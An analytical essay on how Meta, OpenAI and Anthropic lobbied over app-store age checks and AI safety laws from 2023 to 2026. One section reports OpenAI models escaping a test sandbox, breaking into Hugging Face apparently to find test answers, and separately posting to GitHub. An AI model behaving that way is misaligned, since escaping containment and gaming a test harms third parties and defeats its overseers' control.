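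Early in 2025, Snap and X joined Meta in a letter to South Dakota legislators supporting an app-store bill that would have left all three companies with less age checking to do. Pluribus News' *Social media titans back S.D. app store age verification bill* called this the first time the leading social media companies had teamed up behind a state bill on children's online safety.

The Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for app-store laws, is harder to classify. Melissa McKay, a Utah mother and online safety activist, formed it with other advocates in February 2025, according to Pluribus News. McKay had worked closely with a state senator on Utah's law. The alliance wrote a model bill for other states. Its executive director, Casey Stefanski, says the alliance includes more than 100 organisations and child safety advocates.

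Three people familiar with the alliance's funding told Bloomberg that Meta was contributing. Neither Meta nor the alliance directly confirmed or denied this, though Meta said the two had collaborated. When Morris pressed Stefanski about the funding at the Louisiana hearing, Stefanski said the alliance was "happy" to have Meta's support for the bill, but he would not name its funders in the technology industry.

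The report that Meta funds the alliance is probably right, since a group with no money from Meta could easily have said so. The alliance's members may still be sincere, and Meta may not have invented their cause. They resemble the Baptists in Yandle's story, who would have wanted the bars closed on Sundays regardless of who else profited.

### Apple's and Google's resistance

Apple has fought hard too, and helped kill an earlier Louisiana bill in 2024. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, met Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House committee, in person before the committee took up the federal bills. Guthrie told The Verge that Apple had concerns about some of the bills, apparently including those on app-store age checks.

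Apple also provides much of the budget of ACT | The App Association, which presents itself as a voice for small developers. ACT | The App Association (2026) called the federal proposal "Meta's App Store Accountability Act" and warned that it would make small companies collect and store sensitive data about children's ages. The association spent six figures on advertisements urging Congress to pass a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act.

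Its earlier advertisements in four states said that pornography companies were behind the app-store bills. The adult industry's main lobby denied pushing for them, and app stores mostly ban pornography anyway. Legislators heard from one group for the bills and one against, and may not have known that each received money from a very large company.

Google's public policy director, Kareem Ghanem, said the bills let Zuckerberg and Meta "off the hook" and argued that stores and apps should share the responsibility. Google has interests on both sides, because it would have to check ages as the owner of an app store, but its YouTube app would receive the results like any other app.

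The privacy objection is stronger than its sponsors' motives might suggest. Meta compares an app store to a liquor store that checks customers' ages. Apple replies that the app store is the mall and Meta is the liquor store. The mall is the closer comparison, because most of what an app store distributes is harmless to children. Under the Texas law, an adult who only wants a weather app must go through an age check, and the weather company receives data it doesn't need. Apple prefers to let parents decide whether to share a child's age range with an app.

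But Apple and Google also say that individual apps are better placed to check ages, and having apps do it would create its own privacy problem. If 20 apps each ask a teenager for an identity document, 20 companies may end up with a copy. Which system exposes more people depends mainly on how many apps would have to check ages. If only a handful of social networks did, most users would never have to prove their age.

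California adopted a compromise, the Digital Age Assurance Act, in October 2025, with support from both Google and Meta. It requires the makers of operating systems, which on phones means Apple and Google, to collect users' ages and send an age signal to apps, which must request it. As enacted, the law relies on the age the account holder enters and does not require a parent's consent for each download.

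Google's support suggests that it objected less to sharing users' ages with apps than to verifying those ages, obtaining consent and taking the blame for mistakes. Those duties intrude most on privacy and would also cost Google the most.

### The case for a single check

Most parents cannot supervise every app separately. Meta's statement that teenagers move between "dozens of apps a day" describes a real difficulty, though it is self-serving. Carver, who has three daughters, said that parents "don't necessarily have the time, knowledge or tools" to keep their children safe online. A single consent request in the app store, which children have to use anyway, would help parents more than dozens of different settings menus. It would also cover obscure apps that regulators are unlikely to investigate.

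The alliance also makes an argument about contracts. A child who installs an app usually accepts terms that few adults would read, and can do so without a parent knowing. Some of the state bills would stop stores and developers from enforcing such terms against a minor without a parent's consent, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *App store age-gating bills advance* (2026). That provision would also apply to Meta.

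An app-store check also doesn't cover a child who opens Instagram in a web browser or uses an adult's phone. Once a parent has approved the download, the check doesn't limit what the app recommends or who can message the child.

People who want children to be safer online disagree about this last gap. The record of a December 2025 House hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists letters supporting the app-store bill from Concerned Women for America, a police union and a group of Utah organisations. Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, a suicide-prevention group, also sent a letter, but the record does not list it as supporting the bill.

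Other advocates care most about how platforms design their products. At an anti-exploitation group's briefing against the House's KIDS Act, the law professor Mary Graw Leary accused social media companies of seeking a legal position in which they have "no duty to design their products with safety". Someone who agrees with Leary can still support app-store checks, as long as legislators don't treat them as a substitute for safe product design.

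### The duty returns to Meta

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by more than 50 attorneys general, from states and territories, that it had deliberately addicted children to its services. Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* puts the settlement at $17.1 billion and says it includes many of the safeguards found in contested state laws. Meta must now check young users' ages itself, as reported by Knauth and Jones (2026), in *Settlement requires Meta to check young users' ages. How will that work?*

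When Meta announced the deal, it called on TikTok and YouTube to take the same measures, arguing that all platforms should do so because teenagers use so many of them (Meta, 2026). This is reasonable, since a child whom Instagram turns away can open TikTok instead. But a company would also say this if it had accepted an expensive duty and didn't want its competitors to escape it. Meta first asked for laws that would make app stores check ages, and when it had to take on the work anyway, it wanted its competitors to do the same.

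It is easier to show that Meta influenced the state laws than that it benefited from them. Only the Texas law was in force when Meta settled, and the settlement requires the company to do much of the work it had wanted the stores to do. It is also uncertain whether the public lost. Without the app-store laws, these states might have had working age checks on social media, or they might have had none, since courts had often blocked such checks.

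In the usual account of regulatory capture, a large firm backs a rule and small ones object. Here the objectors were Apple and Google, two of the largest companies in the world. They had as much reason to avoid the duty as Meta had to give it to them, though a legislator might have taken their opposition as a sign that the bill was tough on the technology industry. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Meta left in 2024, described "the temptation within a company to try to redirect policymakers towards the company's rivals". Kovacevich is hardly neutral either, since he is a former Google lobbyist and his group's members include Apple and Google.

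The companies' dispute may have made legislation more likely. "When big tech acts as a monolith, that's when things die," said Joel Thayer, who supports the app-store bills. In 2025, legislators in South Carolina and Ohio were weighing competing bills that divided the duties differently between stores and apps. Bloomberg thought the result might be a stricter law than either side wanted.

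## What OpenAI has asked for in public and in private since 2023

OpenAI has asked legislators to regulate OpenAI itself, whereas Meta asked them to regulate app stores. OpenAI's requests began at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where Altman proposed requiring a federal licence for the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025, the company had opposed two California safety bills and asked the federal government to override state AI laws. In 2026 it began endorsing safety bills and asking for stricter ones.

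### A licence for the most powerful models

Altman wanted Congress to set up an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. He left the threshold to Congress. He told the senators that computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a different framework for less capable models because he did not want to stop start-ups, researchers or open-source developers.

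The economist Joshua Gans, writing the next day, called a licence "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". Start-ups would have to satisfy criteria that the incumbents had influenced, and investors would hesitate to fund them. No antitrust case could remove the barrier, because the government would have created it.

The threshold would spare small firms, but start-ups hope to grow, and Gans thought that a successful one would often sell itself to a licensed company instead of applying for its own licence. Suppose a start-up's model would be worth $1 billion with a licence and $200 million without one, and that applying costs $100 million in fees and delay and succeeds 70% of the time. The start-up's expected value from applying is $660 million (70% of $1 billion plus 30% of $200 million, minus $100 million). An incumbent whose licence would cover the model could offer $800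 million, and both sides would be better off. Without the licensing law, the start-up would have refused anything under $1 billion.

Gans preferred that developers register their models and pay for any harm they cause. That would be much easier on start-ups, but it is a poor remedy for the disasters Altman described, because a small company could not pay for the damage.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, drew on his experience there to object to Altman's licensing proposal in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The agency had issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasting licences originally came with expectations about competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop those expectations. The licences ended up protecting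 the companies that held them. Microsoft, whose president had made a similar proposal, is a Brookings donor, so Wheeler was arguing against a donor's position.

Wheeler also argued that a licence for the largest models would not cover the many free ones that anybody can download and alter. He compared them to pirate radio, recalling a station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. This argument is in tension with his first objection, because the better the free models are, the less a licence protects the companies that hold one.

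He would have kept Altman's safety standards and the new agency, and applied behavioural standards to every AI provider. Those behavioural standards could have burdened small firms more than Altman's licence would have, unless the agency adjusted them to a company's size. Congress adopted neither plan.

### The European white paper

A month after the hearing, TIME published documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman toured world capitals calling for regulation. The main document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022.

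The draft act placed its strictest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high risk" systems. OpenAI wanted to keep its general-purpose models out of that category. Several of its requests match the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high risk by default | No such default, but a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments |
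| Drop an amendment that made generative AI high risk if its output could pass for authentic human work | The amendment does not appear |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions or have no material effect on them |

OpenAI also asked for permission to update its systems quickly for safety reasons, without first going through a long official assessment.

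Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of the amendment on authentic-looking output, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to lighten the act's burden on large AI providers, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper contributed. Parliament still had to negotiate its text with the member states before it could become law.

Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. This would shift costs to another company, as the app-store laws Meta supports do. The argument has some merit, because an employer who screens job applicants with GPT-3 knows about that use and OpenAI may not. But the employer cannot retrain the model if it is biased.

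OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the act and OpenAI's public statements about AI's capabilities had changed since 2022. The dates partly support this defence. The white paper came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so it is not evidence that OpenAI was telling two audiences different things at the same time. Altman was also open about his dislike of the act. In May 2023 he told reporters that he had "a lot" of criticisms and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat.

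The white paper also described OpenAI's safety measures at length and suggested that they should be enough to keep its models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company boasted about these measures but rejected proposals to make them a legal minimum.

### Against California, and for preemption

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should make such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

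Newsom's veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, criticised the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". The licence Altman proposed would have had the same focus. OpenAI could want a federal rule and oppose a state one without contradicting itself, but no federal rule was close to passing in 2024, so opposing the state bill meant having neither.

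In March 2025, after President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and asked the industry for ideas, OpenAI asked the administration to shield AI developers from state rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI said that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", and it proposed a voluntary federal scheme in return. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 pending state AI bills that preemption could eliminate.

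This was very different from a licensing requirement. Axios (2025) observed that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. The presidency had changed hands in the meantime, but nothing had happened to make the technology less worrying.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom while the California legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's milder second bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with its own law. Congress had passed no AI safety law, so the available federal frameworks were voluntary. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI warned of a "patchwork" of state rules and asked readers to imagine the Space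 Race if such rules had tangled up California's aerospace industry (OpenAI, 2025).

The company also made the same entry-barrier argument that critics had made against Altman's licensing proposal. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it told Newsom. The argument was fair for many of the bills then before state legislatures, but weak against SB 53, which as enacted requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

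Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after Wiener softened it to overcome industry resistance. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, late that year. Politico reports that both laws followed "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists" and largely reflect what the company wanted. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist, told Politico that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful with the two governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that supported the California law, says OpenAI worked to weaken both laws. Calvin has a personal dispute with the company, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

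A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. But the lobbyist and his opponent agree on who shaped the law, so they are probably right, even though lobbyists like to exaggerate their influence. It is harder to say whether Californians lost by it, since Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and might have vetoed a stricter SB 53 too.

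In September 2026, OpenAI listed SB 53 among the laws it "has supported", without mentioning that it had lobbied against the bill.

### "Reverse federalism"

By May 2026 the industry's campaign to have Congress block state AI laws was failing, and Lehane had a different plan, which he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI would help large states pass nearly identical safety laws until those laws amounted to a national standard, which Congress could later adopt.

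California, New York and Illinois were to pass laws before Congress did. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, SB 315, in May. On 2 June it published a blueprint that, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains, proposed writing the three states' approach into federal law.

Lehane modelled the plan on the industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists got similar laws passed in state after state while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates see many of those laws as gifts to the companies, largely because people cannot sue over violations. These include Virginia's law, which Amazon reportedly drafted. Lehane told Politico that AI would be different because OpenAI wanted fairly strong rules that would give the public confidence in the technology.

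The Illinois bill gives his view some support. It required outside audits in addition to the disclosure and reporting that the other two states required. Calvin had expected OpenAI to lobby for a copy of the California law, without audits, and said he was pleasantly surprised. He thought the company had made a "deliberate reset" after an approach he called reactive and haphazard.

The plan can restrain states as well as encourage them. In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, OpenAI warned that states adding their own provisions would cause "policy creep". It asked states to keep to published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Developers would find one set of rules easier to follow, and federal agencies have access to classified information that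 states lack. But a state that tried stronger rules would depart from the plan.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The network wants a national framework that would override state AI laws. It has spent heavily against the House campaign of the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, another law OpenAI says it supported.

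Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, sees no contradiction in this. If OpenAI mainly cares about "who holds the pen", it can work with states whose laws it helps to shape and still want Congress to overrule the rest. This explains the shared goal of a single national standard, but not why OpenAI would praise a law while its president, Brockman, paid to punish the law's sponsor. The money is Brockman's, not the company's, so the two may disagree. Even so, a state legislator thinking of going beyond OpenAI's preferred text might still worry about being targeted in the same way.

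### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models escaped from their isolated test environment onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Several days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

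According to KQED, California's new law, SB 53, did not require a report because it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. KQED also reports that the bill was weakened on its way to the governor, but it does not say that any earlier draft would have covered such a test, so its reporting does not establish that the industry's lobbying caused this gap.

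Altman met lawmakers in Washington on 29 July and told reporters afterwards he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. No other major AI lab had called for changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

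OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect the whole development process against models that try to get around internal security. Its narrow definition of a serious incident covered a model that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face hack. In a separate incident, disclosed a day before the hack was, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. That escape probably would not have counted under the August wording.

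In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, said that the new duties could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Kimura's argument depends on California later extending the duties to smaller companies, because SB 53 exempts those with less than $500 million in revenue. For now the amendment could only burden other large developers, especially any that had not already paid for similar safeguards. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, though his company would probably benefit from them.

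### The September endorsements

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to act before it adjourned and to require common tests, independent assessment, better cybersecurity and incident reports. He said the rules should bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, exempt start-ups, and not become a way to restrict open models. Altman had offered start-ups and open-model developers similar assurances in 2023.

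*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a compulsory check on a model's alignment before deployment among OpenAI's requests. Lehane's post describes such a check only as something OpenAI had introduced for its own new model, Astra.

In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving organisations that assess AI risks, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, SB 1119 protects young people who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 requires DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in its models' abilities.

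These endorsements came too late to have much effect, because the legislature had already passed all four bills. Stanciuc reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI could still encourage him to sign the other two.

On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. Lehane's July post had already said that federal law should require independent audits, though CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called the September statement the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. It may have been the first time OpenAI backed one in a particular bill.

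OpenAI supported the bill's audits but did not endorse the whole bill. The bill's sponsors had narrowed the provisions overriding state law during seven weeks of consultation, according to a statement from Representative Lori Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. It is unclear from OpenAI's support for the audits whether it would accept that change.

At the same time, OpenAI was backing a second effort in Congress, the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might leave the industry to police itself.

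### Why did OpenAI change its position?

Steering explains much of what OpenAI asked for up to the summer of 2026, because the company's interest in mandatory rules rose and fell with the threat of strict ones. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, when ChatGPT had alarmed Congress. In 2025, when the White House was friendly, it asked for voluntary cooperation and preemption of state laws, and it turned to the states once Congress had failed to block those laws. Lehane more or less described this strategy when he told Politico that regulation was coming to California, New York and Illinois anyway, and that the only question was "what kind".

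OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits is the main evidence against this explanation. Two states already had laws that OpenAI found acceptable, and if it had wanted only to keep the rules mild, it would have asked Illinois to copy them, as Calvin predicted. It might have endorsed the audits because it expected to lose that argument, but only if Illinois legislators were committed to audits whatever OpenAI did. Calvin, who knows these negotiations well and has little reason to flatter the company, did not explain the endorsement that way.

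Lehane published his July post the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the post is a useful baseline for judging whether the intrusion changed OpenAI's position.

| Subject | 15 July 2026 | By mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Wanted in state and federal law | Still wanted, with support for the FRONTIER Act's mandate |
| Monitoring of models in development | Not among the core elements for state laws | California should require it |
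| Assessment of AI risks | States should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts | Federal rules preferred, but California may approve the assessors meanwhile |
| Additions to state law | A risk of "policy creep" | Common standards should not freeze requirements in place |
| Pace of development | No proposal | Shared standards for when to slow or stop |

OpenAI supported audits and a mandatory federal law before the hack, so the hack cannot explain that support. It explains the monitoring proposal much better, because that proposal addressed the failure that had just embarrassed the company. OpenAI's softer position on state laws also appeared within eight weeks of the hack.

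OpenAI gives a slightly different reason. In his September post, Lehane attributes the change mainly to the models' growing abilities. Astra had become capable enough that the company thought it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, so OpenAI paused some of its work on the model until it had better security. Delaying a valuable product is costly, which is some evidence that the concern was sincere, although OpenAI is the only source for how much the delay cost. But after a public break-in, the company would have needed better security even if its executives' views on regulation had not changed.

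A third explanation is that OpenAI had concluded it could not stop new rules and wanted credit for supporting them. The four California bills fit this explanation best, because their texts were settled and OpenAI could no longer shape them. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported on 5 September that the company was enlarging its policy staff as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI intensified. But a company that only wanted credit could have apologised for the hack and waited, without asking California to reopen a law it already complied with.

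A company that expects new rules may also be trying to steer them, since steering is worthwhile only when a strict law is likely enough to pass. It would behave in much the same way whether it had given up resisting or begun to bargain, but the difference should show in how it responds to a bill that can still be amended. In 2025 OpenAI bargained by working to make New York's law match California's. It has so far praised the part of the FRONTIER Act that it likes.

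OpenAI's plans for the end of 2026 fit all three explanations. Two days before the midterm elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would soon propose mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI systems. Democrats were likely to win the House, and the industry expected Washington to treat it more harshly. Lehane said that the company could "chase the moment" or "seek to inform the moment", and that its urgency about safety came from the models' rapid progress. His team had been collecting proposals since August, after the hack but well before the election.

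A speed limit would restrict OpenAI's own research, so the limit's terms will reveal more than the announcement. A limit that OpenAI's safeguards already satisfied would barely affect the company and might slow a less careful competitor. If OpenAI has changed its mind about the danger, it should also accept a limit that delays its next model, in a bill written by someone else.

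## Anthropic's endorsements and its draft federal bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported AI safety laws more often than its large competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused the company of using regulation to capture the government and hurt start-ups. A year later, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices, and safety campaigners accused the company of trying to keep regulation weak.

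### Amendments to SB 1047

SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that OpenAI opposed, would originally have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Senator Wiener changed this. Its letter, quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, recommended "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened, rather than decide in advance what precautions they should take against catastrophes, which the letter called "still hypothetical". Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency for frontier models.

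Wiener dropped the agency and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and weaker enforcement would have helped every developer it covered, so these requests don't look like an attempt to burden small rivals. The better objection is that deterrence works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $20 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $200 million. Spending $500 million to remove the risk would be worthwhile for the public but not for the developer.

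Anthropic's defenders say it was trying to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. The veto doesn't settle whether they are right, since it shows that Newsom wouldn't accept the weaker version either. Amodei's August letter is hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that Anthropic tried to defeat the bill, because a company with that aim could have said that the amendments didn't go far enough.

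### SB 53 and Massachusetts

On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first major technology company to endorse SB 53, Wiener's second bill, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic backs California's SB 53 AI bill*. By then legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

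In its endorsement, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, such as publishing a policy on how they evaluate and reduce risks. It also praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected large companies of wanting this. But Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies, so the law would have given it little advantage over them and would mainly have stopped them from abandoning those policies later. That would be useful to a company that feared less careful competitors, and also to one that only wanted to avoid being undercut.

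Anthropic did not welcome every state bill. In June 2025 Clark, a co-founder, criticised New York's RAISE bill for unclear definitions and for giving companies only 72 hours to report a loosely defined "safety incident". He also warned that large fines for technical violations were a risk to smaller companies. Like OpenAI's similar warning about SB 53, this warning was weak, because RAISE was aimed at developers that spent more than $100 million on training.

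The 2026 Massachusetts proposal is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a burden. It would require large AI developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal set Anthropic against Google and OpenAI. If Anthropic had only wanted to keep state laws mild, it could have joined them or stayed out of the dispute. It might still gain if its competitors found the evaluations more expensive or disruptive than it did, but those competitors include Google, which can easily afford the evaluators.

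### Sacks's accusation

The dispute with Sacks began in October 2025, after Clark published an essay arguing that people should be both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

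Clark said he found the attack perplexing, and that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei replied in a public statement on 21 October. He pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold, which spares start-ups. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He also said he would have preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys".

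All four had something at stake. Sacks was a venture capitalist whose firm invested in start-ups, and he worked for an administration that wanted to override state AI laws. Clark and Amodei own part of Anthropic, which was worth $965 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Hoffman's venture firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. He was also an early backer of OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board, so he would not have gained from rules that favoured Anthropic over its competitors. But he was a prominent Democratic donor with political reasons to disagree with Sacks.

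Amodei's answer about customers applies only to start-ups that build on Claude, such as one making an accounting tool. They pay Anthropic, so it wants them to flourish, but start-ups that train their own models compete with it. The revenue exemption is a better reply because it protects both groups. A start-up that builds models might still worry about outgrowing the exemption, but by then it would have half a billion dollars a year in revenue to help pay for writing a safety policy.

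Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's role in state legislation. Hundreds of state AI bills, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk, were already pending six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. His charge of fear-mongering is harder to test, because Anthropic benefits if customers think its products are powerful and its competitors' are reckless, whether or not the fear is justified.

### From the June framework to the leaked draft

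By 2026 Anthropic was publicly asking for more than disclosure. In June, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as slow, and the company published a legislative framework with it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates AI research. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules "to lock in its own dominance".

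According to Quartz (2026), the framework also opposed federal preemption of state rules unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

Anthropic had other reasons to want to shape the law that month. It was preparing to go public and was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. Congress was also discussing a deal that would override state AI laws in exchange for online safety legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* argues that the company was trying to set the terms of the debate. That would be steering in the broad sense, though publishing a proposal is the most transparent way to do it.

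In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Politico published the draft bill on 16 October. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the story relied on three people who knew about the effort. A spokesperson confirmed the draft. The spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", in a statement reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

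The leak matters because outsiders can rarely compare what an AI company says in public with the legal text it hands to legislators.

### When the government could act

The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control.

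Anthropic took these numbers from California law, and its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended them on that ground. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, while the draft used them to limit when the government could step in. A high threshold does little harm in a disclosure law, because companies can plan for a disaster long before it is close. In a law about stopping a model, the same threshold combined with the word "imminent" could force the government to wait until it is almost too late.

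Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said that the thresholds had always been a compromise between the industry and people who feared AI. Since July, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had provided a real incident to test them on. It killed nobody and there is no sign that it caused anything near $1 billion in damage, so the government would have had to prove that the models were about to do something much worse. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

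### Who may evaluate, and who pays

The draft would have had independent evaluators periodically examine developers and their models. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

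Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. The draft set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

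The ban on contingent fees would do little to prevent this. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $10 million a year, and the evaluator finds a problem that delays a model and costs the developer $200 million. The evaluator still gets its fee, but the developer can hire somebody else the next year. Evaluators who want to keep their clients would know this even if no developer threatened to replace them.

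Clark had helped design a solution to this problem three years earlier. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), he and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to regulate, but each would need a government licence, and the government would set the results they had to achieve.

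| Question | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work? | Private regulators with a government licence | Evaluators who certify themselves and register |
| Who decides what they must achieve? | The government | The bill lists the risks, and Commerce cannot set standards |
| Who chooses and pays them? | The regulated company | The developer may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
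| What can they do? | Regulate their clients | Assess developers and report imminent risks |
| What happens to a lax one? | It can lose its licence | It has no licence to lose |

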